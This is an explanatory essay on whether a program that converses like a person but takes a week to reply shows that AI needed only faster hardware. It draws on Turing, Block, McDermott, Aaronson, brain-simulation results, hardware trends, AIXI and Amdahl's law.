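# Machines that would pass the Turing test but reply too slowly, and whether more hardware would make them practical

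## A machine that converses like a person but takes a week to reply

In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a more definite replacement for the question "Can machines think?" One puzzle about the test imagines a program that converses as well as a person but needs a week for each reply. A natural view is that such a program would be most of the way to artificial intelligence (AI) and would need only faster computers. The opposing view, which also dates from 1950, is that computers were already fast enough, or nearly so, but lacked a suitable program. People on both sides often mean different things by "more hardware".

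### The hypothetical

The slow machine is an imaginary program that converses as well as a person but takes a week to answer each message. A judge who read the transcript of a long conversation, with the dates removed, could only guess which party was the program. The delay is its only fault, but a large one. A chat of twenty exchanges, which two people might finish in ten minutes, would take twenty weeks.

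This description assumes that a program can converse like a person. A reader who doubts that will reject the slow machine too, and facts about processor speed are irrelevant to the doubt. The description also leaves open why a reply takes a week. The program might need an astronomical number of operations on a fast computer, or a modest number on a very slow one. The operations might have to run one after another, or many processors might be able to run them at the same time. The benefit of faster hardware depends on these details.

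Hardware here means the physical processors that carry out operations and the memory that holds information. A program is the set of instructions that the hardware follows. Latency is the time between a question and its complete answer, and throughput is the number of answers a system produces per unit of time. The slow machine's problem is latency, which can stay the same even when throughput rises. A thousand copies of the machine on a thousand computers would produce a thousand answers a week, or about one every ten minutes, but each person would still wait a week for a reply.

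Many present-day programs are models, meaning that their behaviour comes from a long process of automatic adjustment on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Training compute is the amount of computation used to produce a model, and inference compute is the amount the finished model uses to answer. If the slow machine is a model, it spends the week on inference, and we cannot tell from its description how much training compute it needed.

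This hypothetical has no known author, and no early printed or posted version that includes the week's delay has been found. A loosely related idea appears in a reader's comment on *Understanding an AI's Timescale* (2014), a discussion thread on the technology news site Slashdot. The commenter guessed that the first generation of AI would be slow, because programmers might find the right algorithms first and only later make them run in real time by tightening the code and improving the hardware. The comment was about consciousness rather than conversation and gave no figure for the delay.

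### Turing's test and his forecast

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Their answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that their voices and physical abilities don't affect the result. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he restates the question with a man as the machine's opponent, which is closer to the test as people now describe it. The interrogator may ask about any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem.

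The idea of the slow machine comes more from the paper's account of digital computers than from the game. Turing divided the computer into a store for information, a unit that carries out individual operations, and a control that ensures the machine follows its instructions in the right order. Programming the machine means putting the appropriate instructions in the store. From this, Turing argued that digital computers are universal, meaning that, "considerations of speed apart", any one of them can do the work of any other, given enough storage and a suitable program. His example of a slow computer was Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design in wheels and cards that nobody completed. It would have run about 100 times slower than the electronic computer at Manchester, itself one of the slower machines of 1950.

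Because digital computers are universal, if one can converse like a person, a far slower one with enough storage can produce the same replies later. A program that answers in ten seconds on one computer will take a week on another that is about 60,000 times slower. Whether the slow machine could exist is therefore the same question as whether any digital computer could converse like a person. Whether anyone would discover the slow version first is a separate question.

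Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The 70 per cent is the judge's success rate, not the machine's. A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the machine would only have to bring an average judge to within twenty percentage points of chance, in a conversation with room for only a few exchanges. The slow machine meets a much higher standard by definition, but it could not give even one reply in five minutes.

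Turing made other forecasts for other standards of success. In a 1951 radio broadcast, he said it was probable that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to guess whether typed answers came from a man or a machine. When the mathematician M. H. A. Newman asked him in a broadcast the next year about a match with no questions barred, Turing said it was at least a hundred years away.

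### What Turing thought was missing

In his 1950 paper, Turing thought that computers probably did not need to be faster to hold a conversation. Their parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he expected this margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. They did need more storage. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits, so a store of 10^9 binary digits would have to be some 6,000 times as large. Turing judged 10^7 practicable with the techniques of the day and trusted engineers to achieve the rest.

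Turing wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that at that rate about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years, if none of their work was thrown away. Working every day, they would produce about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, enough to fill the whole store he had forecast. He remarked that a quicker method seemed desirable, and proposed writing a comparatively simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then educating it.

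Turing's argument about speed is the weakest part of his case, because it compares one component with one nerve cell and ignores how many work at once. The physiologist Sir Geoffrey Jefferson, who took part in the same broadcast as Newman, gave estimates of ten to fifteen thousand million cells for the brain. Suppose that ten thousand million cells all work at once, and that a computer has to deal with them one at a time. Even if each of its operations is a thousand times faster, the computer is still ten million times slower overall. The count is crude, and Turing would have disputed it, since he believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of the brain's storage. But it shows how a program could be right in every detail and still take a week to answer on a machine whose parts are faster than nerve cells.

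By 1952 Turing took time more seriously. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC discussion broadcast that January, Newman complained that too much of the talk was about future machines and too little about how long they would take. He said that a routine to make the Manchester computer find the best chess move by analysing every possible variation would take an hour or two to write, but thousands of millions of years to run. He thought it most unlikely that engineers would ever make computers more than a thousand or two times faster than they then were. Turing answered that the time factor was the one question that would involve "all the real technical difficulty". He took some comfort from the fact that the brain does these things in a reasonable time, which suggested that the difficulties might be less bad than they looked.

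Newman's chess routine is an earlier example of a program that works but is too slow to be useful. A reply time of a week is a small computational shortfall by comparison. A two-thousandfold speedup, Newman's most generous figure, would cut the chess routine's run from a thousand million years to half a million years, and the week to about five minutes.

### Two claims about hardware

"More hardware would do it" can mean that an existing program already converses like a person and would reply faster on better equipment. It can also mean that nobody has such a program yet, but that enough equipment would bring the ability to converse into existence. People who argue about the slow machine switch between these claims without noticing, partly because both call for buying the same hardware.

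Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May, used an analogy to separate the problem of equipment from the problem of programming. Two men want to write their autobiographies, and the one who has had the more eventful life needs more paper and has to take more trouble over what to say. Getting the paper is at most a technical or financial problem. Knowing what to write is a more fundamental one, and it becomes worse still if the writer knows nothing about the subject, such as family life on Mars. Turing said that programming a computer to behave like a brain was like trying to write that treatise on a desert island, where paper is also short. The paper stands for storage. Existing computers probably had the speed but not the storage, and a suitable machine would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. Even with enough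 storage, nobody knew what program to write.

Hardware that speeds up a working program can't necessarily make a failing one work. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* (2021) compares two computers trying to solve x + 2 = 5. One is the fastest supercomputer in the world, but its program tries only negative numbers. The other is a pocket calculator whose program starts at 0 and goes up by 1. The calculator reaches 3 on its fourth attempt, and the supercomputer never does. The calculator's program would find the answer sooner on the supercomputer, but no amount of speed would help the program that tries only negative numbers. The example is somewhat rigged, because the supercomputer's method excludes the answer from the start. A program that searches more widely, or that learns, may succeed with more computation where it failed with less, so whether faster hardware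 helps a failing program depends on its method.

More hardware could also help produce a machine that converses like a person without making it reply any faster. Turing proposed educating a "child machine", but he did not expect to find a good one at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Suppose that an experimenter uses a thousand computers to teach a thousand different child machines at once, and that exactly one learns to converse like a person. With a single computer, the search might have outlasted the experimenter's career, so the extra hardware did produce the ability. Now suppose that the successful program takes a week over each reply, and that its computation is serial, meaning that steps must wait for earlier steps and extra processors do not shorten the work. The other 999 computers cannot make the reply arrive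 sooner. In present terms, the extra hardware provided training compute but did not reduce inference latency. The example is artificial, but training is also where more hardware most helped the conversational machines that people eventually built.

The example assumes that the slow machine can already converse like a person, so only the claim about speeding up applies to it directly. To conclude that AI needed only bigger computers all along, one must also assume that somebody had such a program, could have written one, or could have used the bigger computers to find one.

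## Whether a reply that takes a week can pass the Turing test

A machine that takes a week to reply would fail any live Turing test, because the test would end before its first reply. It could pass a test by letter if the human's answers also took a week to reach the judge. Whether such a pass should count depends on whether speed is part of intelligence, which philosophers disagree about.

### Time limits

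Turing's five-minute limit, which would rule out a machine that takes a week to reply, comes from his forecast of how well computers would play the game. His description of the game sets no time limit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the length of the test, the number of exchanges and the judge's success rate as adjustable. In practice, interviews for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for conversational programs, usually lasted five minutes, as did those in the 2025 experiments with language models.

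The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) makes a time limit part of the definition of the Turing test in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The test is an exchange of text that lasts an hour, or any other period the organisers fix in advance, and the machine passes if judges then do no better than chance at picking out the human. He expects roughly fifty exchanges in the hour, which would take fifty weeks at one reply a week. A year-long test would satisfy his definition, but the judge would still notice that one party answered in a minute and the other in a week.

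There has to be some limit, if only because people die. The philosopher Ned Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that few humans could pass a test that lasted ninety years, even with twelve hours between question and answer so that they could eat and sleep. At a week per reply, ninety years would allow about 4,700 exchanges, or some 94 hours of talk at McDermott's pace, which is enough for a judge to learn a lot. Good evidence of a pass also requires many trials, and extra computers could run them in parallel. A hundred copies of the slow machine could complete a hundred year-long interviews in one year.

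### What a delay gives away

Even when messages are typed, a judge can notice how long the replies take. McDermott imagines a judge who asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203. Most people would take longer over the division, so the judge would soon detect a program that printed both answers at a steady rate or after random pauses. McDermott therefore stores a time in milliseconds for every character of a reply, so that the program hesitates where a person would, and he forbids typing faster than a person plausibly could. A judge could also type the same line of a nursery rhyme once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was which. McDermott prevents this by having each of the judge's messages arrive all at once.

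Turing recognized that a machine might have to slow down. In a sample exchange in his 1950 paper, the respondent waits about thirty seconds before adding 34,957 to 70,764, and gets the sum wrong by 100. In the 1952 BBC discussion, he said the machine could use tricks such as waiting a bit before answering and making spelling mistakes.

A fast program can easily wait before replying to seem human, but a slow machine has no way to reply sooner. A person might take a week to answer a letter, but the slow machine takes a week even to answer "hello", as long as it takes to write a sonnet. A judge who knows that one of the two parties is a machine can tell which one from this pattern alone.

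### A test by letter

McDermott mentions in a footnote that two sets of judges would remove reaction times from the test. One set would conduct the interviews, and the other would read the transcripts and decide who was human. He calls this a rather drastic change to the rules. The transcripts might still reveal the delay, because an interviewer who has waited a week for a reply may complain about it in the next message.

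A simpler arrangement keeps a single judge and makes the human's replies take a week as well. If the human could spend that week consulting books, redrafting the sonnet and checking the sum, a slow machine that converses as well as a person does in ordinary conversation might not match them. It would be fairer for the human to answer at once and for the organisers to hold the answer back. The human then couldn't mention Thursday's news in reply to a question from Monday, which a program that started work on Monday couldn't do either.

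The judge might still identify the machine by asking how long the conversation had been going on. A program that imitated someone in an ordinary chat might say ten minutes when it had been four months. The organisers could solve this by giving the program the date with each message. The slow machine would then pass, because we have assumed that only the delay distinguishes its replies from a person's.

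Turing wanted typewritten answers so that physical differences between the human and the machine would not count. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A test conducted by letter would also hide how quickly each of them replies. It would still be Turing's test if slowness is as irrelevant as losing that race, but if slowness is a defect in thinking, the test would hide evidence that the judge ought to have.

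### Block's lookup table

Block argued that good replies are not enough for intelligence, and his example is a machine whose fault is almost the opposite of the slow machine's. He wanted to refute the definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

1. In an hour, people can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. A large enough team could therefore list, in principle, every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party replies sensibly.
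3. A simple machine could store the list, find a string that begins with the conversation so far, and type the next sentence in it. The machine would have a sensible reply to anything the judge typed.
4. This machine is not intelligent. All the intelligence in its replies belongs to the team that wrote them.

Being able to reply sensibly therefore does not guarantee intelligence, and the process behind the replies matters. Block suggests that the team might give the machine a consistent personality by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say.

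The list would be enormous. Suppose that the judge's first message is 100 words long and that each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. That allows 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible messages. Most are gibberish, but the machine needs a reply to gibberish too, since a person would have one. McDermott sets tighter rules on length and spelling and still counts about 10^367 possible messages. Each further exchange multiplies the number by 10^367, so fifty exchanges give about 10^18,350 entries. (McDermott writes 10^17,500, but the difference does not affect his argument.) By his figures, the volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle.

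Block replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He also said that if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the whole list might fit into a space the size of a human head. He suggested ways to shrink the list, such as restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or imitating someone who rambles and doesn't listen. The smaller vocabulary alone would not help much, since 850 words still allow about 10^293 strings of 100 words. McDermott rejects such shortcuts, arguing that anyone who could cut the list down to a practical size would have had to solve the difficult problems of AI research to do it.

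Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, note that looking up an entry in the table takes constant time, while the table's size grows exponentially. This counts a lookup as one step, however far away the entry is. If the 10^400 entries for a single message each filled a cube one Planck length wide, light would need about 10^90 seconds to cross the table. A table that large would be far slower than the slow machine, and only Block's head-sized version would answer promptly.

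The slow machine cannot be a table of this kind or search exhaustively through possible conversations. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second completes about 6 × 10^23 in a week, a negligible fraction of the 10^400 possibilities. The slow machine must therefore find a good reply while ignoring almost all of them. Block's example gives no reason to think that such a program is unintelligent.

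Another of Block's examples is closer to the slow machine. A computer starts with the position and velocity of every particle in your body and calculates their movements, including those of your fingers as you type. The computation needed does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, because the computer solves the same equations repeatedly. Block is inclined to say that this computer isn't intelligent either, since it only calculates trajectories in order to mimic a person who thinks. He would presumably say the same of the slow machine if it spent its week on such a calculation. He would be more willing to call a program intelligent if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, which is how he expects people to build an intelligent machine if they ever do. In both cases his verdict depends on how the program produces its reply, so a faster computer would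 not change it.

### McDermott's reply to Block

McDermott attacks the claim that the table has no intelligence of its own, starting with the people who write it. Suppose an actor sits at the other end of the line and answers the judge as Aunt Bertha would. Nobody would accept this as a test of a machine. Now suppose 10^367 actors each record a reply to one possible message, and the judge receives the recording that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, only with a delay. The actors could also work two messages ahead, then three, until they have recorded the entire table before the interview starts. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the delay becomes so long that the judge is no longer talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people wrote in this way. Block had anticipated part of this objection. He compared his machine to a two-way radio, but said it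 differed because his programmers never hear the judge's questions.

McDermott then describes a way to make the table without actors. He assumes that some program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a message, works out a reply, updates its store of knowledge and waits for the next message. Before the test, a second program creates a separate branch for every possible first message from the judge. Within a branch the message is fixed, so the second program can do the model's work in advance and replace it with an instruction to print the resulting reply. It then does the same for every possible next message, until the branches cover the full hour of conversation. The result is equivalent to Block's table. Compilers, which translate programs into a form that computers can run, routinely make small changes of this kind without affecting what the program does. McDermott asks at which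 step the model stops being intelligent, and sees no plausible answer. He concludes that anyone who attributes mental states to the model should also attribute them to the table.

This argument is not conclusive. A program might lose its intelligence gradually, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time although no single hair makes the difference. A defender of Block could also say that the thinking happened while the second program was working out the replies, and that the table only stores the results. But McDermott makes it harder to dismiss the table as having "the intelligence of a toaster", in Block's phrase. He also assumes that a computational model of a mind is possible, and he acknowledges that his argument will not persuade anyone who rejects this.

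McDermott's procedure would work on the slow machine too. A tester could run the machine in advance on every possible first message, at a week each, and store the replies. The first reply would then arrive at once when the test began. The preparation would take 10^367 weeks on one computer, or one week on 10^367 computers. If McDermott is right, the slow machine and the table made from it have the same mental states, despite their difference in speed.

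### Whether the resources used should count

Block considered a way to rule out his table. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each extra unit of the problem multiplies the resources needed by a fixed factor. One could therefore say that a machine is intelligent only if it replies sensibly without such growth. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it judges the machine partly by its internal workings. He also thought that the condition might exclude people, because human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful.

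Scott Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a computer could in principle pass the Turing test by looking up its replies in a table. The table would be finite because a conversation has a limited length, for which he allows a generous 10^20 bits. Critics of AI who say that no computer could ever pass must therefore mean that passing is impractical because it would take too much time, too much memory or too long a program. Their claim would then be that these resources have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim and doubts that anyone could prove it with present mathematics.

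A slow machine with a reasonable amount of memory and a program of reasonable length would disprove the claim. It takes a week per reply, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of exchanges. It is about 60,000 times slower than a program that answers in ten seconds, however long the conversation lasts. Aaronson says that small quantitative gaps, such as that between n steps and 2n steps, depend too much on the details of technology to be of much philosophical interest. A factor of 60,000 is large, but it is also fixed, whereas the gap between proportional and exponential growth widens as the conversation gets longer.

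Aaronson also cites the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for passing the test might exist but take exponential resources to find. In that case a computer could simulate a brain efficiently, but perhaps only with a program that no human could write. The slow machine is not evidence for or against this possibility, since somebody has already found its program.

Some philosophers go further and argue, in response to John Searle's Chinese room, that efficiency helps to decide whether a machine understands anything. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese produces replies in Chinese by following written rules. The critics say that Searle encourages us to picture something as simple as a giant lookup table, and that a program that conversed equally well could be compact only if it represented concepts, learned and reasoned. Aaronson finds this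 reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it. The slow machine would do well by this standard if its program were compact, since a week of computation uses far less than the computing resources the table would need.

Gauvrit and colleagues argue that passing the Turing test is evidence of intelligence only if the machine has to do so within limited space and time. A limit on space is enough to exclude the lookup table. A time limit of an hour would also exclude a machine that takes a week to reply, but a limit of a year would allow it about fifty exchanges. The lookup table argument doesn't help us choose between these limits, because it concerns resources that no universe could supply, whereas a week's wait is merely inconvenient.

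### Whether a slowed mind still thinks

In the 1980s, also in reply to Searle, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a creature which cannot work out the relevant features of a changing environment in time to act on them is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. A machine that takes a week to reply does badly by this standard, because it could not warn someone about a fire in time, interrupt a speaker or calm a frightened caller. Dennett's argument has less force for questions whose answers will still be useful next week, such as how to prove a theorem or whether to change career.

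The opposing view is that slowing a mind leaves its thoughts unchanged. Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who hold roughly that a mind depends on how its states lead to one another and to behaviour, not on what it is made of. Suppose a program goes through the same steps as a person composing a joke, but takes 60,000 times as long over each. The steps still happen in the same order and for the same reasons. The program could detect the delay only by checking an outside clock, because any internal sense of time would slow down with everything else.

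Whether functionalists have to accept this depends largely on what they count as the same behaviour. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar defends an especially permissive version of functionalism, in which anything with the same inputs and outputs as your brain has the same cognitive properties, whatever happens in between. He applies it to a machine like Block's. In place of your brain, a computer looks up each pattern of signals from your senses in a spreadsheet, sends your muscles the signals listed beside it, and opens the next spreadsheet. Pelczar accepts that this system has a mind. But he defines the relevant properties partly by the states of a brain's inputs and outputs at various times. A slowed brain still has those properties if only the order of the states matters, but it has at best a similar mind if the intervals between them matter too.

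The spreadsheet example also shows why slowness matters more for controlling a body than for writing letters. If each lookup took a week, your body would fall over long before the first signal reached your legs. But players of correspondence chess take days over a move, and nobody doubts that they are thinking about chess. So for conversation, the view that slowing leaves thoughts unchanged seems stronger than Dennett's, but he is right about any task with a deadline.

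The two views disagree about what a hardware upgrade would achieve. Suppose a faster computer runs the same program and replies in ten seconds instead of a week. If intelligence requires speed, the new computer has supplied something the program lacked; otherwise, the program was just as intelligent before the upgrade, which only shortened the wait.

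## Which slow programs more hardware can make usable

Faster hardware can cut the slow machine's reply time from a week to two seconds if the machine is slow by a fixed factor, as when a program runs on too small a computer. It can't do this for a program whose running time multiplies with every step of the problem. Adding processors also does little for a program if each step needs the result of the one before.

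### From a week to two seconds

A week is 604,800 seconds, so cutting a week-long wait to two seconds requires a speed-up of 302,400 times, or about 18.2 doublings. Two seconds is a reasonable target because chat services aim to start replying within half a second to two seconds, according to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), a paper on how much output the hardware loses by meeting such targets. The speed-up would take 27 years if speed doubles every 18 months, or 36 if it doubles every two years. Allowing ten seconds for a reply would reduce the requirement to 15.9 doublings and shorten the time needed by only about four years.

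The machine would become useful long before the last doubling. After nine doublings it would answer in about 20 minutes, which is fast enough for anything people now do by email.

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate, is usually quoted with a doubling period of eighteen months or two years. Measured rates for AI hardware vary considerably with the metric. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grew by 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate 18.2 doublings take 31 years, or between 25 and 42 years over Epoch's range of uncertainty. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

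Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the theoretical peak performance of the P100 from 2016, at 5.5 times the price after inflation. A program gains that much speed only if it can keep the whole chip busy. If it can, a reply that took a week on the P100 would take about 50 minutes on the GB300.

Memory has improved more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which has data up to 2023, reports that memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read from its memory) doubles only every four years. The largest AI supercomputers have grown much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to 2025, according to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck that repeats Epoch's figures. About half of this growth, in proportional terms, came from putting more chips in each machine.

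| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 18.2 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, on the faster rule of thumb | 18 months | 27 years |
| Speed, on the slower rule of thumb | 2 years | 36 years |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 31 years |
| Performance of the largest AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (BOND) | 9 months | 14 years |
| Memory bandwidth of AI chips, to 2023 (Epoch AI) | 4 years | 73 years |

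Nobody knows whether any of these trends will last for decades, and better methods might reduce the work the program has to do. But the range from 14 to 73 years shows that "faster hardware" is too vague for a forecast. The machine's owner needs to know whether arithmetic or memory limits its speed, and whether many chips could share the work.

### Brain simulations

A simulated brain, for example, is slow by a fixed factor, because each second of simulated activity takes about as much computation as the one before. If a person needs ten seconds to think of a reply and say it, a faithful simulation running 60,000 times slower than the real brain would take about a week.

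Published simulations of large networks of nerve cells run much faster than that. In 2013 Japan's K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1.73 billion nerve cells, according to *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), a press release from RIKEN, the research institute involved. At that speed, 2,400 times slower than real time, a ten-second reply would have taken just under seven hours. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion nerve cells, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations at once. One second of activity took 65 seconds to compute when the cells fired about seven times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about thirty times a second. At those speeds a ten-second reply would take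 11 to 20 minutes.

The later simulation processed roughly 140 times as much activity per second as the K computer did, measured by synapses, the connections between cells. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in detail and in how often their cells fire. Not all of the progress in this field came from hardware. TOP500's *Software Breakthrough Paves the Way for Full Brain Simulations on Exascale Supercomputers* describes a new algorithm that cut the time needed to simulate one second from 28.5 minutes to 5.2 on the same German supercomputer.

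Hardware is already fast enough to simulate small networks in real time. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran a full-scale model of a local circuit in the cortex faster than real time on one conventional computer.

None of these simulations conversed. The K computer's network had random connections, and its makers wanted only to test the technology. Lu and colleagues tried a mental task, but one much simpler than conversation. One of them lay in a brain scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team inferred from the scans what input the visual area of the brain had received, and fed the simulation that input instead of the pictures. A separate statistical model then predicted the ratings from the simulated activity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ratings, where 1 would be a perfect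 match.

A speed-up of 65 to 119 times would therefore let Lu and colleagues' simulation run in real time, but it still couldn't talk. They list what their model leaves out, including the changes in synapses through which a brain learns. Its cells average up to 1,000 connections each, while cells in a human brain can have 10,000. Nobody can measure the strength of trillions of individual synapses, so the team drew the strengths at random from distributions fitted to the scans. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a larger simulation, with 86 billion cells and 100 trillion synapses, on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They also kept their synapses fixed, because there is too little evidence about how synapses change across the whole brain.

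Hardware may not be the main obstacle even for more detailed models. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that a moderately detailed emulation of a human brain would need a computing cluster about as capable as Colossus, xAI's AI cluster. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster, and a fly brain would fit on one modern GPU. These estimates are simplified, according to the report, and a real project's needs would depend on its software and on how much of the hardware's peak speed it achieved. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) adds that memory and communication limit simulations of this size more than arithmetic does, so estimates based on operation counts probably understate how hard they are to run.

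### Cost that grows exponentially

The time needed for exhaustive search in chess, for example, grows exponentially with the number of moves searched. If a typical position allows 35 moves, a program has to examine 35 positions to look one move ahead, 1,225 to look two moves ahead, and 35^n to look n moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. Since 302,400 is about 35^3.5, a computer that is 302,400 times faster can search only about three and a half moves further in the same time. A program that could search six moves ahead would reach nine, but not ten. Each further move requires 5.1 doublings of speed, which take nearly eight years at 18 months per doubling.

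The same speed-up helps far more when running time grows slowly with the size of the problem. If running time is proportional to size, the faster computer can handle a problem 302,400 times as large in the same time. If it grows with the square of the size, the problem can be 550 times as large. If it doubles with each added unit, the problem can be only 18 units larger, however large it was before.

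Aaronson explains that computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n^2. The school method of multiplying two n-digit numbers counts as efficient because it takes about n^2 steps. The fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number into primes takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, so it counts as inefficient. The rule has exceptions, since a method that took 1.00000001^n steps would also count as inefficient but in practice would be much faster than one that took n^10,000. Aaronson defends the rule because methods that satisfy it have so often turned out to be usable.

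A conversational program's reply time could also grow exponentially. If it gave its first reply in two seconds and took twice as long for each reply as for the one before, the nineteenth reply would take six days and the twentieth twelve. A computer 302,400 times faster would postpone these delays by 18 exchanges. The slow machine takes a week for every reply, so its delays do not grow. But if we knew only that a program had taken a week over its first reply, we would have to see how long the next few took before we could tell whether a faster computer would make it usable.

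A task may need less computation than a particular method uses. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues against the idea that computational complexity must keep AI weak, points out that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case. One of its examples is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Every known method that always finds the exact answer takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet people have solved one instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible route.

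In conversation, a reply only has to be as good as a person's, and nobody could say what the best possible reply would be. A program that only has to find a good reply can skip almost all of the alternatives, as strong chess programs skip most lines of play. Someone whose program examines every possible reply has to replace that method before a faster computer will make much difference.

### AIXI

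*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an ideal agent, AIXI, that would use unlimited computation to avoid the problem of finding the right program. An agent acts on its environment in cycles, and in each one it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, in an environment whose rules it doesn't know.

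1. It considers every possible program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discards those that contradict its experience so far.
2. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for most.
3. For every policy p, meaning a complete plan for responding to whatever happens, it works out the reward that p would earn if q were the true environment. It multiplies this by q's weight and adds up the results for all the programs.
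4. It takes the next action of the policy with the highest total.

We could apply AIXI to the Turing test by making its actions lines of text and its rewards the judges' verdicts. We wouldn't have to give it a theory of conversation, but it would need experience with judges before it did well.

Hutter says that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules define what a perfect player does, but would not do the same for AI as a whole. Driving a car or surviving in nature would remain hard, because even defining the task is a challenge. He offers AIXI as a possible definition of the whole problem. On this view, people were right to say that AI lacked more than speed, because someone must specify the task before even an infinitely fast computer can solve it.

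AIXI is also uncomputable, which means that no program can carry out these steps, however long it runs. Some of the programs in the first step run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can identify all of them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that, for AIXI in its standard form, no program can even produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle eventually on AIXI's action, although Hutter had described AIXI as computable only asymptotically. Such a program exists for an agent that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward, but a user would not in general know when the program's guesses had settled.

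Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run, called AIXItl. Instead of every possible program, it considers only those that are at most l bits long and use at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward will follow. AIXItl uses only programs for which it has found a proof that their estimates are never too high, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter argues that it is at least as intelligent, by his measure, as any other agent within the same limits. Its computation time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* also gives the time needed to find the proofs before the first cycle, which grows exponentially with the length of proof allowed.

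Suppose the slow machine's program is 10^9 bits long, the size of the store in Turing's forecast. If AIXItl could find the necessary proof about this program, AIXItl with the same limits should do at least as well. But it would need about 2^(10^9) weeks for each reply, a number with some 300 million digits. A computer 302,400 times faster could handle programs only 18 bits longer, or about two characters of text. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes other agents that a computer could run in principle, but "computable" means only that the calculation will end.

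People already know how to specify AIXItl, and in theory it might match the slow machine, but no hardware could make it usable. The slow machine is much more valuable because whoever wrote it has already found one good program among the 2^(10^9) that AIXItl would have to try.

### Dividing the work among processors

Adding processors to a slow machine always raises its throughput, but it shortens the wait for a reply only if the processors can share the work on that reply.

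Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. Let T be the time that a reply takes on one processor, and let s be the fraction of T that consists of serial computation. N processors can divide the rest equally, so the reply takes

sT + (1 − s)T/N

and the speed-up, which is T divided by this time, is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/s without reaching it. A speed-up of 302,400 is therefore possible only if s is less than 1/302,400, which means the serial part must have taken less than two seconds of the original week.

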